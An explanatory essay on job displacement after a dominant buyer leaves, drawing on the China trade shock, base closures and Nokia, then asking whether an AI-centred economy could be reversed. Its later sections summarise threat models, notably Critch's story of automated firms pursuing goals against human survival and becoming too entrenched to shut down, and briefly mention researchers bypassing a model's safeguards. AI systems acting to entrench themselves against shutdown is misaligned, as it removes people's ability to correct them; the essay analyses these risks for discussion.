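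Research in other states found smaller losses that still lasted for years. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found that displaced workers in Connecticut earned over 30% less at first and were still earning as much as 15% less six years later. It attributed Pennsylvania's larger losses to the unusually high share of workers there who claimed unemployment benefits. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that people in Washington State who lost jobs during the Great Recession earned 16% less five years later, mainly because their hourly pay had dropped and recovered slowly. Only 17% of the loss came from having left an employer that paid everyone well.

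Few workers have losses close to these averages. If nine people lose 10% of their income and the tenth person loses all of it, the average loss is 19%, although nobody loses 19%. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among West Germans whose firms closed between 2000 and 2005, where a minority with catastrophic losses pulled up the average loss.

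According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, of the people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years, 66% were working again in January 2026, 18% were looking for work and 16% had left the labour force.

### The China trade shock

Many American factory towns lost their customers to Chinese competitors in the 1990s and 2000s. A furniture maker whose orders stopped was in much the same position as one that had lost a dominant buyer, even though no single buyer had left. By 2011, the competition had eliminated about 1 million US manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million US jobs overall, according to MIT's *Q&A* with the economist David Autor, who studied these towns with David Dorn and Gordon Hanson.

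They compared commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Some zones specialised in goods such as textiles and furniture, where Chinese imports grew quickly, and others didn't. American imports can also change because American tastes change, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's rise.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes per head in 2019. Real incomes seem to have fallen outright in many zones, even after allowing for cheaper goods. The paper found a similar pattern, though with effects of a different size, in places that had lost coal-mining jobs since the 1980s.

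A critic writing for AEI, an American think tank, objected that this method measures how some areas did relative to others, not the effect of trade on the whole country. This is a good reason to be careful with the national total of 2.4 million jobs, but it matters less for judging how a town fares after its customers leave.

The 2021 results couldn't show whether the people in a zone in 2019 were the same people who had lost their jobs. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, answered this by using linked records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The table shows the effect on a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average.

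| Effect on a more exposed zone since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Share of working-age people with jobs | −1.4 points | about −1 point |

By 2019 these places had more than replaced the jobs they lost, but a smaller share of their people had work because the population had grown faster than the number of jobs. Suppose a town has 1,000 working-age adults and 700 of them have jobs. If it gains 50 adults and 21 jobs, 721 out of 1,050 have jobs, and the employment rate falls from 70% to 68.7%.

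Most of the new jobs went to other people. Many were too young to work in 2000 or had come from abroad, and women gained far more of the jobs than men. The work was mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, which tend to pay less than manufacturing.

The former factory workers' employment rate fell by about one percentage point by 2010 and had nearly recovered by 2019, but many were by then working in lower-paying industries. Those in the exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected them to move away. Workers who had been among the highest paid recovered most of what they had lost, while the others became less likely to get well-paid jobs.

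Manufacturing itself never recovered in these zones, and its losses were still growing in 2019. Few of these losses came from factory workers leaving for other jobs. More came from a drop in the number of young men without degrees entering manufacturing. An industry can therefore disappear from a town partly because it doesn't hire the next generation, even if many of its existing workers stay until they retire.

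### When the army leaves town

A military base is closer to a single dominant buyer. When the government decides to close one, it withdraws its spending, and no other army will take over. Local people usually expect a disaster, and consultants often predict that each job lost on the base will lead to further job losses in local shops and other businesses.

*Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures* (Hooker and Knetter, 1999) tested these predictions using county data on American bases that closed between 1971 and 1994. Counties usually lost less than one job in total for each job lost at a base. If a base with 1,000 jobs closed, a consultant who assumed that each job supported another would predict a loss of 2,000 jobs, but the county might lose 900. Income per head in the counties hardly changed.

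This is partly because much of a base's workforce leaves with it. A soldier transferred to another state doesn't compete with local people for work. The Congressional Research Service (2007) also pointed out that bases can be fairly isolated from the local economy. A soldier who lives and shops on the base spends less in town than a factory worker would.

Again, some places had bad outcomes that the averages don't show. Of 83 American counties where a base closed, a third never regained as many civilian jobs as they lost. Rural counties tended to lose a larger share of their jobs than urban ones and to grow more slowly afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011) also warns that closures may do more damage in places that were already declining.

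The effects were worse in Germany when the United States withdrew many of its troops after the Cold War. Local employment fell by 53 jobs for every 100 soldiers who left. Towns collected less tax, so they cut spending and raised tax rates on businesses and property. Workers who lost their jobs when a base closed were still less likely to be employed years later, and those who found work earned about 9% less per day.

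The German results show why income per head in a county can be misleading. When soldiers leave, both the county's income and its population fall, so income per head may stay the same even if a civilian mechanic who worked at the base now earns much less.

### Finland after Nokia

Nokia once made more mobile phones than any other company. In 2000 it accounted for about 4% of Finland's national output and roughly a fifth of its exports. It was also the most important customer for many Finnish suppliers and the most important employer of the country's engineers.

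After Apple and Google entered the market, Nokia's phone sales collapsed. Elcoteq, which had grown by assembling phones for Nokia, went bankrupt in 2011. The next year Nokia announced it would close its phone factory in the town of Salo. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014, and a year later Microsoft decided to close its own site in Salo.

Finland's output fell by about 8% in 2009 and took roughly a decade to return to its 2008 level. The causes included Nokia's decline, the global financial crisis, falling demand for paper and weaker trade with Russia, and their effects are hard to separate.

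Oulu and Salo lost the same employer. Oulu, a northern city with a university and many wireless engineers, attracted foreign chip companies that wanted to hire them. Salo was smaller and had relied much more on the factory, and its unemployment rate rose to around 15%.

Nokia tried to make the layoffs less painful with a programme called Bridge, which helped people find work, retrain or start a business. It spent about €50 million on some 18,000 employees in several countries, or around €2,800 each, and they started about 1,000 companies. Some would have started one anyway, and a new company may not last or pay as well as the old job.

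Finland no longer makes mobile phones on a large scale, but Nokia still makes equipment for phone networks. An engineer who knew about radio signals could move into network equipment more easily than someone who had assembled phones.

### What made recovery easier

| | The place | Its former workers | The old industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| China trade shock | More jobs by 2019, but a lower employment rate | Mostly back in work, often in lower-paying industries | Still shrinking in 2019 |
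| American base closures | Small losses on average, larger in some rural counties | Soldiers moved to other bases; outcomes for civilians are less clear | Few bases reopened |
| Nokia | Oulu did better than Salo | Engineers had more options than assembly workers | Phones went, network equipment stayed |

Workers seem to lose much less when their skills are useful elsewhere. In Pennsylvania, manufacturing workers who lost their jobs and found another in the same narrow industry were still losing 17% of their earlier earnings five years later. Those who moved to a different manufacturing industry lost 19%, and those who left manufacturing lost 38%. Some of that gap may exist because the most capable workers had the best chance of getting another factory job.

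The evidence on how age affects earnings losses is mixed. In their Pennsylvania study, Jacobson and colleagues found that workers born in the 1930s lost about as much as those born in the 1940s, and slightly less than those born in the 1950s. *Job loss is not always a disaster—but for some, it is* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) reports that older workers generally lose more. The Pennsylvania study left out anyone born before 1930 and anyone who stopped earning altogether, so it may have missed the older workers who did worst.

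Education doesn't protect everyone either. According to the Chicago Fed, workers with a bachelor's degree earned 36% less than comparable people ten years after losing a job, while those without one earned 18% less. Hanushek and colleagues report the opposite pattern, and in the China study workers without degrees had the most trouble adjusting. Graduates in specialised, well-paid jobs may have more income to lose, and can lose a larger share of it while remaining better off than most people.

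Losing a job to new technology may be slightly worse than losing it because a customer left. Goldman Sachs found that people who left occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than people who left more stable ones, and their earnings losses were somewhat larger (Fortune, 2026). Goldman's explanation is that the technology that eliminated their jobs also made their skills less valuable to other employers.

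Laid-off workers lose much less when other employers nearby are hiring. Workers who lost their jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, during a severe slump, were still losing 34% of their 1979 earnings five years later. For those who lost their jobs in Philadelphia in 1985, when business was good, the loss was still substantial, at 19%.

Empty buildings and land are useful only once someone else can move in. The American military closed bases in four rounds between 1988 and 1995 and offered 504,000 acres of surplus land to new users. *Military Base Closures*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the military had transferred only about 72% of it by September 2004. Some bases needed expensive environmental cleanup before transfer. In Salo, the former phone site became a business park, but even when such a park is full, its tenants may not employ the people who used to work there.

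Public money can help a place without helping the workers who lost most. Autor and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that pensions and public health insurance for retired factory workers may have paid for many of the new health care jobs in the exposed zones. Hanson told the Brookings Institution that places hit by such shocks could get larger unemployment payments, wage subsidies and training designed for the region. Workers who move keep money paid to them individually, while a subsidy for new local businesses may mainly benefit newcomers. Without enough outside money, the German towns had to raise taxes just as they needed new employers. A fund like Loudoun County's would at least delay such tax increases.

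The speed of the withdrawal matters because local employers can hire only so many people at a time. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs because a buyer leaves, and other local employers can hire 200 of them a year. If all 1,000 lose their jobs on the same day, they wait an average of two and a half years for new ones. If 200 lose their jobs each year for five years, the average wait is about six months, and the last to go have had years to prepare.

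American base closures gave communities some of that time, because the law allowed the military up to six years to complete them. But a slow withdrawal doesn't help much if other employers aren't hiring. Chinese competition built up over many years, yet the exposed zones didn't replace their lost jobs until after 2010. A slow decline can also hurt the people who stay. The Pennsylvania workers' earnings began to fall three years before their jobs ended.

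## Could an economy built around AI demand be reversed?

When Nokia's factory in Salo closed, its workers could look for jobs in the rest of the Finnish economy. If a large part of an economy came to serve AI companies and AI systems, workers who lost those jobs would have fewer other jobs to look for. Some researchers think this dependence could become impossible to reverse in practice.

Whether an economy built around AI demand could be reversed depends on which part one wants to undo. Switching off an AI system can take minutes, but moving workers and factories to other uses can take decades.

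| What might be reversed | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The use of one AI system | A company withdraws a model | Another model, or people who can still do the work |
| The position of one company | Customers leave an AI company for its competitors | Competitors with enough capacity |
| The organisation of work and investment | Engineers, factories and power plants stop serving AI | Other customers, new skills and time |

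None of these requires restoring the earlier economy exactly. A country whose chip engineers moved into medical equipment would be less dependent on AI demand even if it had never made medical equipment before.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

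Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing, so one of Anthropic's suppliers set off the events that took its best product off the market.

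Most users could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which kept working. In *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, Marchandon reported that executives at Siemens, Renault, Orange and the software company ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported growing interest in open models, which a company can download and run on its own computers, so nobody can withdraw them later.

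Governments couldn't switch so easily. Mukherjee and Marchandon reported in *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* that European alternatives were still scarce. French President Emmanuel Macron discussed with other G7 leaders and AI executives how "trusted partners" might get access to the best American models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

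Companies that sell chips and data centers to Anthropic had little reason to change their plans. Anthropic still needed computers for its other models, and three weeks is short compared with the time it takes to build a data center. A shop whose customers used purchasing agents running on Fable 5 might have noticed a larger effect, since agents can start to choose other products when they switch models.

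The episode shows that a government can get a leading model withdrawn within hours, and that users can cope for three weeks. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone had time to reorganise their work around it. Withdrawing every advanced model after companies had used them for ten years would be a much harder test.

Even this reversal was incomplete. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter that also blocks some harmless programming requests and passes them to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable 5 had become worse at biology and coding.

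### Replacing one AI company

Anthropic seems to have kept its lead despite the withdrawal. Ramp, a payments company that tracks what American businesses spend on AI, put Anthropic's share at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 percentage points in a month, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had 39.7%. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using its products, but Anthropic kept its lead then too.

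The American companies did much worse on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% in January to 33% by June, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*. Little of this drop can be due to the order. Park (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* that Chinese models had held at least 30% of the traffic every week since 8 February, and they cost 60 to 90% less than American ones.

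The two sets of figures are compatible, because developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A business that has trained its staff on one company's tools may take longer to switch. But some businesses with a lot invested do switch. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, used to build on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and recently built a model on Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Harvey says its new model does better than Fable 5 on complex legal work.

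One company's position therefore looks fairly reversible, at least while competitors are close behind. But switching to a competitor doesn't make the economy less dependent on AI. Harvey's new model also needs chips, electricity and data centers, and if cheaper models lead people to use AI more, a shift away from Anthropic could increase demand for all three.

### The argument for irreversibility

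The case that the organisation of work and investment could become irreversible has five steps.

1. AI systems or their owners come to direct a large share of all purchases.
2. People and capital specialise in serving that demand.
3. Leaving then costs them more than accepting worse terms.
4. Those who depend on the demand defend it politically.
5. Limiting AI therefore becomes too costly.

Even if each of the five steps is likely, the conclusion could still be doubtful. If each had an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 33%. The overall chance of an irreversible AI economy could be higher, since there may be other ways to get there. For example, an AI company with strong enough military backing might not need any suppliers to defend it.

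### Could AI direct a large share of purchases?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy serves people reasonably well only because it depends on their work and spending. Consumer spending is about 70% of US national output, and workers receive about 60% of that output. A café sells coffee because people have money to buy it, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. AI could weaken both links by doing the work and by choosing a company's investments and suppliers. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than their competitors, so even managers who disliked the change might have to go along with it.

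AI purchases could come to make up most of an economy without people becoming poorer. Suppose purchases that serve AI's own growth start at 3% of an economy and increase by 40% a year, while all other purchases increase by 2%. AI's share would pass half in about 11 years, and other spending would by then be about 24% higher than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people keep their living standards but direct a shrinking part of the economy. If AI purchases grew by 15% a year, their share would take about 29 years to pass half. At either rate, growth could stop long before that point.

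The best objection is that software can make a purchase without being the reason for it. If an AI agent orders my neighbour's groceries, my neighbour still eats them, and the agent has to buy food my neighbour likes. AI agents could handle 90% of all purchases while human wants drove as much of the economy as they do now. AI companies' own spending is less clear-cut, but they buy chips mostly because they expect people and businesses to pay for the results.

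*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how demand might stop reflecting what people want. In Critch's story, companies adopt software that automates management. Automated mines, factories and service firms trade most easily with each other and come to need very little from people. Critch calls the result a "production web". Human directors remain but can no longer follow what their companies are doing. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too closely tied to people's basic needs, to shut down.

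Companies have always traded with each other. Steelmakers, for example, sell most of their steel to other firms. The new element in Critch's story is a chain of trade that no longer ends with a person. That requires the companies' owners to stop wanting dividends or lose the ability to demand them. A shareholder who wanted to buy a house would have good reason to interfere. Critch answers that competition favours the companies that spend the least time satisfying humans, but a company that pays its owners nothing may also find it hard to raise money from them. The story is a coherent possibility rather than a forecast, and the evidence is thinnest for this first step.

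### Would people and capital specialise in serving AI?

Some memory makers have already rebuilt their factories for AI chips. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a much larger change in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect AI to get good at office work before robots get good at physical work. For a time, AI would direct human labour. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would tell them what to do in real time and coordinate whole factories. Former office workers would take physical jobs because nobody would need their old skills.

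Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| Each worker becomes more productive | about 2 |
| Firms become better organised | about 3 |
| More people do physical work | about 2 |
| Combined | about 12, which they round to 10 |

The estimate comes from a self-described rough research note and is probably too high for a rapid change. The best firms owe part of their lead to better machines, which good advice can't supply. Doubling the number of workers also won't double output if they have to share the same trucks and furnaces. Wages could rise or fall. Each worker would be worth more to an employer, but so many people would be looking for physical work that employers might not have to pay them more.

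It is less clear that AI-directed workers would be specialised. Someone who can do any job by following instructions through an earpiece can change employers easily, and so is not tied to one buyer. But they may never learn the trade, and would then depend heavily on having an AI system to direct them, whoever employed them.

The people who build AI may also be able to move to other work. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models them as software architects, scientists and engineers who could also do valuable work in other industries, so AI companies have to pay them well. Much of the capital is also useful elsewhere. A power station that supplies a data center could supply a steelworks instead, provided the steelworks exists and is within reach of the grid.

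### Would leaving cost more than staying?

A single firm could easily return to its old trade, as in the earlier switching example. This is harder for a whole economy, because the old trade shrinks as everyone leaves it.

Skills may be the hardest part to replace. Kulveit and colleagues warn of "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill because they expect AI to take it over, perhaps long before it can. Suppose a country has 100,000 machinists, of whom 2,500 retire each year, and it stops training new ones for ten years. It then starts training 5,000 a year, twice the usual number, but each takes four years to qualify. By the time the first ones start work, only 65,000 machinists are left. The total then rises by 2,500 a year, so it takes another 14 years to get back to 100,000, which is 18 years after training resumed.

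The estimate depends on enough teachers being left and on young people believing the jobs will last. It could also be too pessimistic, because AI systems might make very good teachers, and a country that wanted to rely less on AI could still use it to train people.

Servers wear out or become obsolete within several years, which makes it easier for a country to reduce its dependence on AI demand. It can buy fewer replacements instead of scrapping the servers it has. If servers last five years and a country replaces only half of those that wear out, its stock falls by a tenth of the original number each year and reaches half after five years. Suppliers would still lose sales, but on a schedule they could plan for. The cost of leaving depends heavily on how fast a country leaves, and a cost that would be large if paid all at once can be quite bearable when spread over a decade.

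### Would those who depend on AI defend it?

Hirschman expected exporters to lobby for good relations with their main customer, and people who earn their living from AI would have a similar incentive to oppose limits on it. Jackson and Kanik's model suggests how strong that incentive could become. It divides workers into those needed to build AI, those AI can replace, and those, such as nurses and managers, who use AI but neither build it nor can be replaced by it. As AI improves, the builders' pay grows faster than national output, the third group's pay grows at the same rate as output, and replaceable workers' pay falls.

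The gap between the builders and the replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is. While AI and people do the same work side by side, an employer won't pay a person more than it would pay for the equivalent AI. In a competitive market, that price also equals the cost of building it. Putting the two together gives

builders' pay ÷ replaceable workers' pay = (kA)^(1/c)

where A is AI's productivity, c is the builders' share of the cost of making AI, and k is a constant that depends on c. If c is one half, the ratio rises with the square of A, so doubling AI's productivity makes the ratio four times as large. Training more builders wouldn't narrow the gap, because AI companies would hire them and make more AI, which would push down replaceable workers' pay as well.

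Small groups with a lot at stake often win in politics. Suppose a limit on AI would cost 100,000 AI engineers $50,000 a year each and save 50 million other people $200 a year each. The limit would save twice as much as it cost overall, but each engineer would have far more reason to write to a politician about it than someone who would save $200.

This is hard to apply to AI because AI's opponents can have a lot at stake too. A translator who has lost most of her income will care as much as the engineer, and there may be more translators. Residents of Loudoun County have pushed for limits on data centers, even though the data centers pay a large part of the county's taxes. People who depend on AI have a reason to defend it, but they weigh that reason against others.

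Governments might be more reliable defenders than workers. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue needs productive citizens less, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine fear that AI will have the same effect everywhere, because whoever controls it will be able to get rich without anyone else's work. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then replace more senior people.

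Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the money in a public fund. Countries that already have strong institutions might handle AI income equally well. But most Norwegians kept their jobs and went on paying taxes, so Norway's government never stopped needing them. Managing the income well would be harder for a democracy in which AI had replaced most workers, and nobody knows whether it would succeed.

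### Would limiting AI become too costly?

A country can limit AI without shutting it off. It could stop new data centers but keep existing ones, ban AI from certain decisions, or require companies to keep enough trained people to take over. These measures have very different costs, so some could still be affordable even if an abrupt shutdown would be a disaster. Similarly, a country that would lose power if it stopped burning coal overnight may still be able to reduce its coal use.

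Competition between countries is a better reason to expect high costs. If one country restricts AI and others don't, its companies may lose business abroad and its AI companies may move. The June order illustrates part of this problem. Washington could remove two American models from the market but couldn't withdraw the Chinese open models that people had already downloaded. Fortune (2026) reported that even before the order, the four most-used models on OpenRouter in one week were all Chinese. A limit on one country's models may have less effect on how much people use AI than on which models they use.

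Countries can sometimes solve such problems by agreeing to act together, but each would worry about the others cheating. The cost of a limit therefore depends on diplomacy as well as on how specialised the economy has become.

### When AI replaces the workers it first hired

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed labour to be a temporary stage, whereas the argument so far treats AI as a buyer that needs people and can therefore exploit them. They expect that once AI has made people as productive as they can be, companies that want more physical work will have to build robots, which will eventually do everything better than people. They add that this isn't inevitable, because people could choose to stop.

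The change might come quickly after a slow start. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots able to build more robots could at first double in number about once a year. If they began with the capacity of a million workers and kept doubling every year, they would match a billion workers after ten years, with half of that capacity added in the tenth year. After five years, they would match only 32 million workers, and a factory worker might reasonably believe her job was safe.

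Being replaceable is a different problem for a worker from having only one possible employer. In the earlier one-employer town, each worker added $40 of value an hour, and the employer hired 150 of them at $25 an hour. Suppose a machine can now do the same work for $12 an hour. The employer won't pay more than that for the last worker it hires, so it hires only 10 people, at $11 an hour.

| | Without the machine | With a machine at $12 an hour |
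|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage | 150 hired at $25 | 10 hired at $11 |
| Minimum wage of $12 | 150 hired at $25 | up to 20 hired at $12 |
| Minimum wage of $30 | 200 hired at $30 | nobody hired |

A $30 minimum wage created 50 jobs when the employer had no alternative to human workers, but it now eliminates the few that are left. A union has the same problem, since its members can't threaten to withhold work that a machine does for less. If the machine's cost falls below $10 an hour, nobody in the town will work for a wage the employer is willing to pay.

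Replacing workers with AI also weakens the argument that their dependence would make the economy irreversible. People defend a buyer because they don't want to lose the income it provides. Workers who have already lost that income no longer have this reason, and millions of them might vote to restrict AI.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these people would have lost their power along with their jobs. They couldn't strike, they would have little money for boycotts, and a state that taxed AI profits wouldn't need their taxes. In the worst case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible".

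There are two dangers: people may want to keep serving AI because they can't afford to stop, or they may want to limit it but no longer be able to. People face the first while the economy depends on their work and the second once it no longer does, so the same group can't face both at once, although some workers could still be well paid after others had been replaced. An economy could also move from the first danger to the second. The best time to set limits would be while AI still depends on many workers, which is also when the most people would lose income as a result.

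Public payments could prolong the dependence after the jobs had gone. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid every adult $20,000 a year. Adults with no other income would have as strong a reason to protect the AI companies' profits as Pullman's tenants had to stay on good terms with Pullman. They would be safer than those tenants in one respect, because a law that pays everyone equally can't be used to punish one person for complaining.

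### Competing AI buyers

A worker who can sell to five AI companies is much less exposed than one who can sell to only one. Competition among buyers is why Nvidia can charge its largest customers so much, and it would also help electricians and engineers. But it does nothing for people whose work none of the five companies wants.

Competition in the AI industry could make things worse for displaced workers. Jackson and Kanik compare a competitive AI industry with a monopoly that raises the price of AI to increase its profits. The monopoly sells less AI, so the economy changes more slowly. It hires fewer builders and displaces fewer workers, and the pay gap between the two groups is narrower, but total output is lower.

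A supplier to AI companies should therefore want many of them, while a translator might prefer a single one that overcharges. Both would probably do best with competition plus a tax that compensates the translator, because competition would leave more money to fund the compensation, but voters might not pass such a tax.

A single company could decide to leave some decisions to people, but under competition each company that did so would risk losing business to the rest. Competition therefore probably makes the reorganisation of the economy faster and harder to stop, even though it gives sellers better terms and makes any one buyer easier to replace.

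### Public spending that replaces lost demand

If AI companies cut their orders, governments could spend more to make up for it, as they have in past downturns. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, roughly a tenth of a year's national output. A fall in AI spending worth 3% of output would be much smaller than that package.

Money can arrive faster than suitable work, however. A government could order hospitals and railways, but a factory that makes memory for AI chips can't produce either. Public spending would keep shops and restaurants open while the factory's workers looked for other jobs. Ordering more AI chips to save the factory would help much less, because the suppliers would then depend on the government and still have no other customers.

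A government that relies on taxes from AI companies would lose revenue just when it needed to spend. A country that borrows in its own currency can usually cover the gap for some years, but a county like Loudoun can't.

If AI permanently replaces workers, compensating them requires permanent taxes, and Jackson and Kanik show that the right tax changes over time. If AI is a monopoly, its profits are at first too small to cover this compensation, so the government would also have to tax the well-paid people who build it. Later, the profits grow enough to cover the full cost. The tax rate needed to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living rises and then falls, because the economy eventually becomes so rich that a small share is enough. The rate needed to give them an equal share of the gains keeps rising. Real taxes would do more damage than those in the model, where taxing wages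 doesn't discourage anyone from working.

### The United States after 1945

The largest buyer ever to leave the American economy was the US military. It spent about $83 billion in fiscal year 1945, more than a third of national output, and about a ninth as much three years later.

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence spending, fiscal year | $83 billion | $43 billion | $13 billion | $9 billion |
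| People in the armed forces, mid-year | 12.1 million | 3.0 million | 1.6 million | 1.4 million |
| Unemployment rate | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

In the two years after World War II, more than 10 million people left the armed forces, about one in six Americans who had been working or serving. The unemployment rate rose by two percentage points but stayed below 4%, although many economists had expected mass unemployment. Factories made about 70,000 cars in 1945 and more than 2 million in 1946.

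Measured output fell by about 12% in 1946, one of the largest drops on record. That figure is a poor measure of how people lived, because most of the lost output was weapons and the government had set their prices. The low unemployment rate is slightly misleading too. Many women left or lost their wartime jobs and stopped looking for work, so they didn't count as unemployed.

The American recovery after the Second World War is the best evidence that an economy can adjust to a very large change in demand, but the United States had several advantages that an AI economy might lack. Families had saved more than a fifth of their disposable income during the war and hadn't been able to buy new cars, so they had money to spend and many things they wanted to buy. Car makers had stopped making cars for only about three and a half years, and their workers still knew how to build them. Other industrial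 countries were in ruins and needed American goods.

The US government had also planned for the end of its wartime buying. A 1944 law set out how it would compensate suppliers when it cancelled their contracts, and the GI Bill of the same year paid for veterans to study or train. Nvidia's suppliers have purchase commitments, but nobody has promised them that AI demand will be wound down in an orderly way.

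People did not expect the economy of the Second World War to last. A machinist who built bombers in 1943 assumed that she, or the man she had replaced, would do other work afterwards, and few people chose a career or a town expecting the war to continue. If AI demand grows for 20 years, many workers will never have done any other kind of work, and their employers may have long since sold the machines they used before.

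The conversion also depended on employers needing people. Car factories in 1946 hired former soldiers because machines couldn't do most of the work. If AI spending collapsed because the technology had disappointed investors, employers would still need people, and a recovery like the postwar one would be possible, though probably slower. But if people lost their jobs because AI worked very well, new customers could appear and still have machines do the work.

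Some of the military's demand came back. In 1953, during the Korean War, defence spending reached about 14% of national output. In 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, warned that the military and the arms industry together could gain too much influence over government.
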